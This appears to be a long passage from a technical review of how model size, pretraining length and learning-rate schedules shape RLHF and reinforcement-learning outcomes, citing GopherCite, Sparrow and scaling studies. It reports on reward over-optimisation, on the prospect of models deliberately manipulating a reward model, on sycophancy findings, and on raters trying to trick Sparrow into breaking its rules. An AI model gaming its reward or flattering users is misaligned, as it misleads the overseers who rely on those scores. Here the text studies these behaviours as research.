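Differences in the tests may explain part of the disagreement between Anthropic's and OpenAI's results. Most of Anthropic's tests were multiple choice, while OpenAI's models had their largest drops on translation and on finding short answers in a passage. A model that has learned to write full, conversational replies could score badly on those two tasks even when it is able to answer correctly.

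That can't explain HellaSwag, which both companies used. Anthropic's large models improved on it, while OpenAI's got worse without the pretraining text. OpenAI had first trained its policies on written demonstrations, a stage that Anthropic skipped. A 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations lost 5 points on HellaSwag, but it lost only 4 points on SQuADv2, compared with 18 after reinforcement learning. The alignment tax evidently depends on the training method and the test as well as on model size.

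How much ability a model loses during RLHF also depends on how far the training goes. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports that the losses grew as the reward rose. Of the remedies tested, averaging the model's parameters from before and after RLHF gave the best trade-off.

### Why a tuned small model can match an untuned large one

Bai and colleagues scored policies of different sizes with the same 52-billion-parameter preference model. Reward rose with the square root of the KL divergence along roughly parallel lines for the different sizes. Larger policies started with higher reward, and their reward stayed higher throughout training.

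Suppose a small model starts with an average reward of 0 and a large one with 1, and training adds 1 to each. The small tuned model then scores the same as the large untuned one, but it's still one point behind the large tuned model, so a person would prefer the large tuned model's answer about 73% of the time. The comparison between the small InstructGPT and untuned GPT-3 therefore doesn't show that size matters less after tuning.

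If the lines really are parallel, a developer could estimate the result of an expensive run in advance by adding a small model's gain to a large model's starting reward. However, the experiment put small models at a disadvantage. Almost all of the human comparisons were of answers written by 52-billion-parameter models, so the preference models were trained on little text like that of the small policies. Training was also less stable for the small policies. Small models might have gained more if the comparisons had been of their own answers.

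Human judges can also miss the advantage of a larger model. Askell and colleagues collected about 6,000 comparisons between prompted models of different sizes. Ratings rose steadily from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, but hardly changed between 13 billion and 52 billion. The researchers didn't believe the two largest models were equally capable. They blamed the judging, since the crowd workers had received only simple instructions and had a reason to finish quickly.

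### Reward over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy keeps raising its reward-model score after its answers have stopped improving. Measuring it with human labellers is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of the labels to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored the policies' answers.

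Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model. Counting from zero at the start, the gold score R followed

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-N sampling

In both formulas, α represents the useful part of the proxy's signal and β represents the damage from its errors, which grows as the policy drifts. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at βd, where log d = α/β − 1. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, it peaks at 1.79, at a KL divergence of 20. If training continues to a divergence of 148, the gold score falls back to its starting value, even though the proxy's score may still be rising.

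Larger proxies had a smaller β, and in reinforcement learning α stayed about the same. In the example, lowering β to 0.35 raises the peak to 2.24 and moves it to a KL divergence of 41. A larger reward model therefore lets a developer train for longer and reach a better result. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

Developers can also collect new comparisons partway through and retrain the reward model. If they split the same total drift into k rounds, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k, assuming α and β stay the same in every round.

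Gao and colleagues also compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters trained against the same proxy. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less. Both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same, although a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's mistakes sooner. Drawing on the Bayesian view of RLHF, the researchers suggest that a larger policy may simply be a better model of the human demonstrations, which improves the starting point without adding pressure on the reward model.

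Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend. The gold model was also no bigger than the larger policy, so its scores may not reflect some of that policy's improvements. Gao and colleagues caution that their formulas may fail for future models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which the models they tested could not do.

### Whether larger policies gain less from RLHF

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested larger policies, with 9 billion, about 32 billion and about 200 billion parameters. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, RLHF raised the average score on tests of mathematics, programming and graduate-level science by 4.4 points for the smallest policy and by 1.9 for the largest. Gains also shrank as policy size increased when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, so having a reward model smaller than the policy can't fully explain the decline.

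A high starting score leaves less room for improvement, but this probably explains only part of the difference. The smallest policy averaged about 32% on these tests before RLHF and gained 4.4 points, which removed 6.5% of its errors. The largest policy gained 1.9 points, which would have removed the same share only if it had started at about 71%, a very high score for these tests in 2024.

Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model hold larger policies back. A better reward model did help the smallest policy. With four answers sampled per prompt, training with a 9-billion-parameter reward model raised its average score on five tests from 50.7 to 52.3, and training with a 32-billion-parameter one raised it to 53.5. Using the same reward models to pick the best of several answers worked much better than training, so part of the problem may be how the policy learns from the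 rewards.

On AlignBench, which tests how well general answers match people's preferences, the smaller reward model did clearly better. The researchers suggest the larger one had fitted noise in the human comparisons. If so, enlarging the reward model helps more reliably on tasks with right answers than on matters of taste. Their comparison of policy sizes covered only reasoning tests, so it doesn't show whether large policies also gain less in helpfulness or tact.

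### Habits that grow with size

A larger model learns more from its pretraining text, including things developers don't want. In Askell and colleagues' experiments, untuned models wrote steadily more toxic text as their size increased. Adding the sample conversations to the prompt reduced toxicity at every size, and after toxic prompts the reduction was greatest in the largest models.

A model that follows instructions better can also produce more toxic text when told to. When Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT to be as biased and offensive as possible, its toxicity score was 0.26 with 1.3 billion parameters, 0.51 with 6 billion and 0.40 with 175 billion. Untuned GPT-3 scored between 0.25 and 0.29 at all three sizes. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT scored about 0.2 at every size.

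The evidence on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's stated views, is mixed. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) reported that larger Anthropic models were more sycophantic and that RLHF did not remove the tendency. The blogger nostalgebraist (2023) ran a similar test on OpenAI's base models and found no sycophancy at any size, so adding parameters does not always produce it. The different results may come from differences in the two companies' pretraining text or in how the models responded to the question format.

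### Reinforcement learning on mathematics from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) used mathematics problems with checkable answers to avoid the errors of a learned reward model. They trained Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes on more than 50,000 problems, ran each configuration three times and tested the models on 500 other problems.

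Let L be the share of test problems a model gets wrong, N its number of parameters, and X either the compute spent on reinforcement learning or the number of training problems. The results fitted

log L = −k(N) × log X + E(N)

k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

Each doubling of X multiplies the share of wrong answers by 2^(−k), so a model with a higher k removes a larger fraction of its remaining errors. E sets the overall level of error. As model size increases, k approaches a maximum of K, and a model with N₀ parameters reaches half of it. If N₀ were 10 billion, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach 41% of K, a 32-billion-parameter model 76% and a 72-billion-parameter model 88%. Larger models learned faster throughout the range, but extra size helped less beyond 32 billion parameters.

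This seems to conflict with the smaller gains that Hou and colleagues found in larger policies, but k concerns the proportion of errors removed, while Hou and colleagues counted points. The source of the reward also differs. If an unreliable reward model limits large policies, they should do better with an exact checker, and they did. But the two studies also used different models, problems and amounts of training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the reward source. A better test would train the same policies on the same problems, once with a checker and once with a learned reward model.

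#### Which early findings held up

In this experiment, larger models finished with higher accuracy, as they had in 2022. Small runs also helped predict large ones, as Bai and colleagues had hoped. Tan and colleagues fitted their formula to the models with up to 32 billion parameters, and it closely predicted how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would learn.

The results gave less support to the idea that large models avoid the alignment tax. Training on mathematics improved results on other mathematics tests but barely changed those on programming and science, and it made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. Training on a wider mixture of problems might have prevented this.

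The formula also fitted Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, but the Llama and Qwen families reached different levels. At its best, the largest Llama solved about 50% of the test problems, while the largest Qwen, which is almost the same size, solved about 59%. A model's training before reinforcement learning evidently matters in ways that its parameter count doesn't capture. Likewise, the largest model in Clay and colleagues' film-quotation experiment learned nothing.

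### How the best size depends on what is scarce

The results favour a large model when training examples are scarce. After training on the same number of mathematics problems, larger Qwen models made fewer errors. Tan and colleagues could reuse problems up to 25 times without a significant loss in performance, though using them 100 times led to overfitting. Human comparisons could be reused less, as Ouyang and colleagues found that several passes over them quickly made their reward model worse at predicting new ones.

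When compute for reinforcement learning is limited, a middle-sized model can be the better choice. Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen did better than the 72-billion-parameter one for the same compute. The smaller model uses less compute per step, so it can take about 2.25 times as many steps with the same amount. The larger model overtook it only later. Below 32 billion parameters, larger models did better from the start.

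In RLHF, shrinking the policy does not reduce training compute proportionally. A 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT policy had 135 times fewer parameters than the largest one, but training it still required running a 6-billion-parameter reward model and updating a value network of the same size. These two networks probably used more compute than the small policy itself.

These comparisons count the compute used for reinforcement learning but leave out the compute used to pretrain the base model. That suits a developer choosing among existing models. A developer who still has to pretrain one would also need more pretraining compute for a larger model, and could instead use that extra compute to train a smaller model on more text.

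## Experiments that change the amount of pretraining

Two base models with the same number of parameters can be very different starting points, because one may have learned from a hundred times as much text. The compute needed for pretraining depends on both quantities. For each token of training text, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. This gives the usual approximation:

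training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

### Gopher and Chinchilla

In 2022 DeepMind tested how best to split a fixed amount of compute between parameters and tokens. It compared two base models, and it also built RLHF systems on both. The table compares the base models before any preference training. BIG-bench is a large collection of varied tasks.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
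| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Operations, by the approximation | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| TruthfulQA, no examples in the prompt | 29.5% | 43.6% |

The approximation gives Chinchilla about 17% more compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* uses a more detailed count and describes the two budgets as equal. Chinchilla, the smaller model, did better on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and needed less compute to fine-tune and run. It also scored higher on TruthfulQA. RLHF raises scores on that test too, so an improvement there doesn't have to come from preference training.

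DeepMind chose Chinchilla's size after training more than 400 smaller models and fitting their losses with formulas such as

loss ≈ E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, since nobody can predict text exactly. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the text grows. With compute fixed, reducing one of these terms increases the other, and the best balance lies where their sum is smallest. DeepMind found that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion, so a developer with four times the compute should roughly double both.

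The comparison with Gopher doesn't fully isolate the effect of the ratio, because DeepMind also changed the optimiser (the rule for updating parameters), the tokenizer and the proportions of the training text. It also had only two comparable runs at this scale.

Developers have since gone far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) collected the published sizes and token counts of 257 base models. Among dense models (those that use every parameter for every token) with 1 to 10 billion parameters, the median was 1,040 tokens per parameter, 52 times Chinchilla's ratio.

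Developers deliberately train models on more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget and ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations. At Chinchilla's ratio, the same compute would have trained a 77-billion-parameter model, which would probably have had a lower loss but would cost almost ten times as much per token to run. A small model also saves money during reinforcement learning, when the model has to write many answers.

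### Why researchers compare checkpoints

Comparing models from different companies is a poor way to measure the effect of longer pretraining, because the models also differ in their text, tokenizers, architectures and training methods. Any of these differences could explain why the best Llama model in the mathematics experiments scored nine points lower than a Qwen model of almost the same size. Checkpoints saved during a single run don't differ in these ways, so researchers can tune each one in the same way and see how the result changes as pretraining continues.

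A checkpoint from the middle of a pretraining run has been trained on less text than the final one, but it also stopped at a higher learning rate. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and it normally falls as pretraining goes on. Researchers can reduce this difference in learning rate by training a copy of the checkpoint for a short final period with a falling learning rate, or by training a separate model from the beginning for each amount of text.

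### Longer pretraining that made the tuned model worse

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, used supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning, to train checkpoints of OLMo-1B on Anthropic-HH, a dataset from Anthropic's work on RLHF. Before tuning, the model kept improving as pretraining continued. After tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did about 3% worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% worse on the science questions of ARC. A checkpoint from halfway through the run did about as well as the 3-trillion-token checkpoint after the same tuning, so the last 1.5 trillion tokens had brought no overall benefit.

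Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that model was pretrained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, and OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2,500, so the larger model might not have had enough pretraining to show the effect.

"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" argues that longer pretraining makes a model harder to fine-tune because it makes the model more sensitive to changes in its parameters. To test this, the researchers trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text, then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

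This can cancel the benefit of more text. Suppose a model's loss is 3.00, 2.90 and 2.85 at three successive checkpoints, and tuning adds 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. After tuning, the losses are 3.05, 3.00 and 3.05, so the middle checkpoint is best. Springer and colleagues also proved that this kind of decline occurs in a simple linear network, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Each new pattern is one more that a disturbance can damage, and eventually the new patterns are so weak that the added damage outweighs the benefit of learning them.

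A higher fine-tuning learning rate moves the parameters further, so the decline begins after less pretraining. A low enough rate can delay or prevent the decline, but the model may then learn the new task less well. Springer and colleagues tested six tuning datasets, using the learning rate that worked best for each task. As pretraining increased, the loss on web text still eventually rose for four of the datasets, and performance on the tuning task itself eventually got worse for two.

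### Whether the extra text or the learning rate is to blame

The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from one public run, so each was saved at a different learning rate. Springer and colleagues removed this difference in their small experiments by lowering the rate to zero by the end of every run. But the longer runs also spent more steps at low rates, so the experiments still don't fully separate the effect of more tokens from the effect of a falling learning rate.

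In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue that the falling learning rate is the main cause. Their clearest evidence comes from SmolLM3, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it at the end. Fine-tuning altered the model's internal activity by about the same amount at every checkpoint from the constant-rate period. At checkpoints after the rate began to fall, fine-tuning suddenly altered it more and caused more forgetting.

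The proposed explanation concerns how steeply the loss curves upward around a model's parameters. If fine-tuning moves the parameters a short distance from where pretraining left them, then

rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × distance² × curvature

where the curvature is measured in the direction of the move. Doubling the curvature doubles the damage from the same move. Training with large steps tends to keep a model out of narrow valleys, because each step would overshoot the bottom. As the steps get smaller, the model can settle into a narrower valley, which lowers its loss but makes it easier to dislodge. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this link is correlational and comes mostly from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

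In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained some models with the usual falling learning rate and others with a rate that stayed constant after a short warm-up. They then fine-tuned each model on the supervised examples from Tülu 3, trying many learning rates. The table shows, in points, the constant-rate model's average score minus that of the best falling-rate model.

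| Model and training | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, with midtraining | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion, with midtraining | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens, with midtraining | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The gains are small, but the order reversed in all six comparisons. A developer who chose the base model with the best scores before tuning would have chosen the wrong one each time. This experimental finding resembles the theoretical result that a lower loss can go with worse coverage, although the mechanism is different.

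Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), including Springer, found other ways to make long-trained models less fragile in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. In models with 60 million parameters, raising the peak learning rate reduced forgetting after fine-tuning, as did shortening the period at the end of pretraining when the rate falls. Lowering the rate over the last 20% of pretraining gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning, but lowering it over only the last 5% gave the best results afterward.

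They also tried an optimiser that calculates each update from a slightly altered copy of the parameters, which favours parameter values where small changes do little harm. They used it for 50 billion tokens of midtraining on a billion-parameter OLMo-2 model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, or 4,000 per parameter. Compared with ordinary midtraining, this reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics by 31%, so a model can evidently still become easier to tune after that much pretraining.

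### Longer pretraining that helped reinforcement learning

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that more pretraining was consistently useful for chess-playing language models. They chose chess because a program can check every move and small models can learn to play reasonably well. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to a billion parameters, to predict the next token in records of human games. Each move took four tokens, including ones for the piece and the squares it moved between.

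The later stages resembled the training of a reasoning model. In SFT, the models learned to write out several possible lines of play before choosing a move. In reinforcement learning, they solved chess puzzles and received a reward only if every move was right. The researchers ran this last stage on models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, starting from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining.

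Over the range they studied, the results fitted

score ≈ f(pretraining loss) + g × log₁₀(RL compute / reference compute)

The score is the share of puzzles the model solves on its first attempt. The function f is higher when the pretraining loss is lower, so better-pretrained models scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The number g is the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. It grew with the number of pretraining tokens, so models pretrained for longer also improved faster. At the same number of tokens, larger models improved slightly faster too, but the number of tokens had a larger effect.

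Pretraining loss closely predicted the models' final ranking. The rank correlation was 0.93 at a low level of reinforcement learning compute and 0.99 at a high one, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in exact order of loss, lowest first. Loss predicted scores less well just after SFT, before reinforcement learning began.

These comparisons hold the amount of reinforcement learning fixed. If total compute is fixed instead, more pretraining leaves less compute for reinforcement learning, and at some point the extra pretraining is no longer worthwhile. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones.

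The benefits of reinforcement learning were also narrower when the models had 16 attempts at each puzzle instead of one. It barely helped the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse, whereas more pretraining often helped. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning made some correct moves common even though their probability had been below 5%, but it also raised the probability of wrong moves that were already likely.

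Shen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with text. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from web pages about mathematics, and took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They trained each checkpoint for the same short period with a falling learning rate, then applied SFT on worked solutions and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. As before, checkpoints with more pretraining reached higher scores and improved faster.

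### How early reinforcement learning can start

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, looked for when in pretraining reinforcement learning begins to work. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of high-quality text, a fifth of it mathematics. At various checkpoints, they applied reinforcement learning with checkable answers, SFT on worked solutions, or SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

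After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, or 4 tokens per parameter (a fifth of Chinchilla's ratio), reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onward, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, even though it showed the model no worked solutions.

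The early result was less reliable than these averages suggest, because they leave out runs that failed to improve at all. These failures occurred with some random seeds between 4 and 10 billion tokens. The text also had a much higher share of mathematics than an ordinary web crawl, so a model trained on a more typical mixture would probably need more tokens before it solved enough problems to learn from its successes.

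On harder competition problems, reinforcement learning on the original checkpoints did worse than SFT. To try to fix this, Bansal and colleagues pretrained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same 50 billion tokens, and another 1-billion-parameter model with 10 billion extra tokens, mostly about mathematics and reasoning. The larger model scored higher than the original both before and after reinforcement learning, but it did not improve any more than the original had. The 1-billion-parameter model with the extra tokens improved considerably more.

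By the compute formula, the larger model needed four times as much pretraining compute as the original, while the extra text added only 20%. Improving a model for one kind of task may therefore take much less compute if the developer adds suitable text instead of making the model larger. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the extra text's subject from the effect of its amount, and there is no equivalent result for general helpfulness.

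### Why the results disagree

The tuning method accounts for some of the conflict. Springer and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which Bansal and colleagues found harms unrelated abilities more than reinforcement learning does. When both methods started from the same checkpoints, SFT on mathematics lowered scores on six unrelated tests by an average of 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. But SFT can't be the whole explanation, because the chess and mathematics models also went through it, and those with more pretraining still performed better.

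The choice of test probably matters as well. Shen and colleagues trained chess models on chess puzzles and mathematics models on mathematics problems, then measured the skill they had just trained, so forgetting other skills would not have lowered the scores. Springer and colleagues also measured general abilities, and some of their results fit this explanation. When they taught OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving those answers, while scores on some text tests fell. But the decline on AlpacaEval counts against this explanation, because it was in the skill that tuning was meant to teach.

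The studies also covered different amounts of text. The mathematics model in the chess study saw between 10 and 200 tokens per parameter, and Bansal and colleagues' smaller models saw at most 60. OLMo-1B declined only after about 2,500 tokens per parameter. More pretraining could help at first and do harm much later, in which case both results would be right for the ranges tested. The median for recent models of 1 to 10 billion parameters is 1,040, which falls between 200 and 2,500.

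The learning-rate schedule is the explanation with the best experimental support, because Yano and colleagues changed it while keeping the amount of text the same. It may also help explain why the mathematics model showed no decline, since each of its checkpoints ended with an equally long period of falling learning rate. If the schedule is the main cause, developers can keep the benefits of long pretraining by changing how pretraining ends.

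None of these experiments used human preferences or a learned reward model. RLHF often begins with supervised fine-tuning, so an overtrained base model could lose abilities before preference training starts. Mixing pretraining text into the later updates prevented most of InstructGPT's losses in ability. It might help here, but none of these experiments included it.

### Choosing a checkpoint to tune

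More pretraining does not always help reinforcement learning. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) studies models that control robots. On some tasks, a much earlier checkpoint overtook a later one after enough reinforcement learning. Before that training, the earlier checkpoint had succeeded less often on its first attempt but more often when it had many attempts. Among checkpoints with similar first-attempt scores, success over many attempts was the better predictor of the final result.

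Qu, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that language model checkpoints with higher accuracy after SFT sometimes performed worse after identical reinforcement learning. Success over many attempts and loss on unfamiliar examples were much better predictors of performance after reinforcement learning.

A developer can save several checkpoints and test them before choosing one. When post-training took as little compute as it did for InstructGPT, fully tuning several checkpoints added little to the total. Developers who now use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning can save some by sampling many answers from each checkpoint, or giving each a short trial run, and continuing with only the most promising.

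## Model sizes that developers report and their reasons

Experiments have not identified a best size for the starting model, so developers also choose a size for practical reasons. The sizes they report are weaker evidence than experiments about which size works best, because budgets and products influence the choice and few developers publish comparisons with other sizes. Their reports are more informative about constraints such as memory and the cost of running the model.

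### The range of 10 to 280 billion parameters

Anthropic's seven models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and only the two largest had more than 10 billion. A common claim is that RLHF starts from a model with 10 billion to 280 billion parameters. Both figures appear in the introduction to RLHF that Nathan Lambert and three co-authors wrote for Hugging Face in December 2022, but in different passages and not as advice. The upper figure is the size of Gopher, the largest model DeepMind had documented using. The lower one comes from a passage on reward models that gives the range of Anthropic's models as 10 billion to 52 billion, although an earlier passage gives it as 10 *million* to 52 billion.

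The lower limit also leaves out much of OpenAI's work. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes early experiments on a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues tuned models of three sizes, the smallest with 760 million parameters, to answer questions using a text-based web browser.

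The table lists these systems with InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant, and two systems from DeepMind, GopherCite and Sparrow.

| System | Year | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 experiments | 2019 | 774 million | 774 million |
| Reddit summaries | 2020 | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | same as policy |
| WebGPT | 2021 | 760 million, 13 and 175 billion | same as policy |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion | 6 billion |
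| Anthropic's assistant | 2022 | 13 million to 52 billion | 52 billion when comparing policy sizes |
| GopherCite | 2022 | 280 billion | 7 billion |
| Sparrow | 2022 | 70 billion | 70 billion |

Small models were good enough for some narrow tasks. Stiennon and colleagues trained theirs to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to those written by the original posters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only on example summaries. Size still helped after RLHF, as the 6.7-billion-parameter model clearly outperformed the smaller one. Some of its success came from writing longer summaries, but after the researchers corrected for length, labellers still preferred its summaries to the originals about 65% of the time.

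Developers also disagreed on how large the reward model should be. Hugging Face suggested that it might need about as much capacity as the policy, because it has to understand the same text. Bai and colleagues found that each doubling in size made preference models more accurate by roughly the same amount. Yet the policy was 29 times as large as the reward model in the largest InstructGPT, and 40 times as large in GopherCite.

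### GopherCite

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained Gopher to answer a question and support the answer with a word-for-word quotation. The system sends the question to Google Search and gives the model up to about 4,000 tokens of text at a time from the resulting pages. The model then writes a claim, the title of a page and a passage from that page.

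No suitable examples of this format existed, so the researchers put a few in Gopher's prompt and had it generate tens of thousands of candidate answers. Contractors picked out the good ones, and the researchers fine-tuned Gopher on about 5,000 of them. They stopped after only 60 updates to keep the model close to its base version and preserve the variety of its answers.

The researchers trained the reward model on about 33,000 pairs of answers. People compared most of the pairs, but the researchers generated about 5,800 automatically from a fact-checking dataset. The reward model's input was only the question, the claim and the quotation, not the full web pages, which may help explain why a small model was adequate. The researchers then trained the policy by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They ran six cycles of collecting ratings and retraining, first on short factual questions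 and then on questions from ELI5, the Reddit collection.

In the final tests, raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to support it. The table gives the percentage of answers that met both conditions, on 115 short questions from the Natural Questions dataset and 121 from ELI5. The last two rows use best-of-N sampling.

| Version | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
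|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, one answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (16 for ELI5) | 74.8 | 66.9 |

Human-written reference answers scored 83.5% on the short questions. GopherCite's best score, 80%, came from supervised fine-tuning and selection, without reinforcement learning. The margins of error were 6 to 8 points, so the gap between 80% and 74.8% could be chance. But reinforcement learning clearly helped less when the system could choose among many answers. Menick and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning had made the answers less varied, leaving less to choose from. They had also used four times as many ELI5 questions as short ones during reinforcement learning.

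A supported answer can still be false. On TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3% of answers from a supervised version of GopherCite plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan.

Menick and colleagues also compared model sizes. They fine-tuned versions of Gopher with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 280 billion parameters on the rated answers, and used the same 7-billion-parameter reward model to choose among up to 64 answers from each. Quality rose clearly with size, which supports choosing their largest model, at least for supervised tuning. However, they tested no size between 7 billion and 280 billion, and they did not repeat the reinforcement learning at each size.

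### Sparrow

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) built Sparrow from the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which was trained on far more text than Gopher. Sparrow holds a conversation, answers follow-up questions, and can search the web for evidence. It also has to follow 23 rules, such as not making threats, not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings.

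In one task, raters chose the best of several replies. In another, they tried to trick the model into breaking a particular rule, then recorded whether it had. The researchers trained two kinds of reward model from Chinchilla, one to predict the raters' preferences and one to predict rule violations. Asking raters about specific rules rather than harm in general made them agree more often about what counted as a violation.

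After supervised fine-tuning on good replies, the researchers used reinforcement learning with a reward that combined the preference score with the average score on the rules. Sparrow generated both sides of some conversations, and its replies became the starting point for further training.

The final system wrote eight candidate replies, four of them based on search results, and showed the user the one with the highest combined score. When it gave evidence, raters found the answer plausible and supported by that evidence 78% of the time. Much of the 78% came from choosing among eight replies. With the same selection, a supervised version reached 76% and plain Chinchilla with a good prompt reached 71%. The margins of error were 2 to 3 points. People trying to make the final system break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

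Reinforcement learning also increased some biases. On one test of gender stereotypes, where zero means no bias in either direction, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.10. A rule about individual replies can stop the model from stating a stereotype, but it can't reveal a tendency that appears only across many replies.

Glaese and colleagues compared Sparrow and GopherCite on GopherCite's ELI5 questions. Raters preferred Sparrow's answers 63% of the time. The two systems had similar rates of plausible and supported answers, 54% for Sparrow and 59% for GopherCite, with margins of error of more than 7 points. Sparrow chose each answer from 4 candidates, while GopherCite chose from 16 written by a model four times as large. Generating Sparrow's candidates therefore took roughly a sixteenth of the compute.

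A well-trained 70-billion-parameter model could therefore match a 280-billion-parameter one on this task. The comparison doesn't show the effect of size alone, because the pretraining, human data and reward models also differed.

### Total and active parameters in current models

GopherCite and Sparrow were dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture of experts divides much of the network into smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Mistral's Small 4, for example, has 128 experts and uses 4 at a time. It has 119 billion parameters, but only 6 billion are active for each token. The 4 experts would account for less than 4 billion of these active parameters, and the rest are used for every token.

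The table gives the sizes of some well-known models whose parameters anyone can download.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 7, 13 and 70 billion | all |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 8, 70 and 405 billion | all |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Qwen 3, largest dense model | 2025 | 32 billion | all |
| Qwen 3, largest mixture | 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion |
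| Ministral 3 | 2025 | 3, 8 and 14 billion | all |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2026 | 119 billion | 6 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion |

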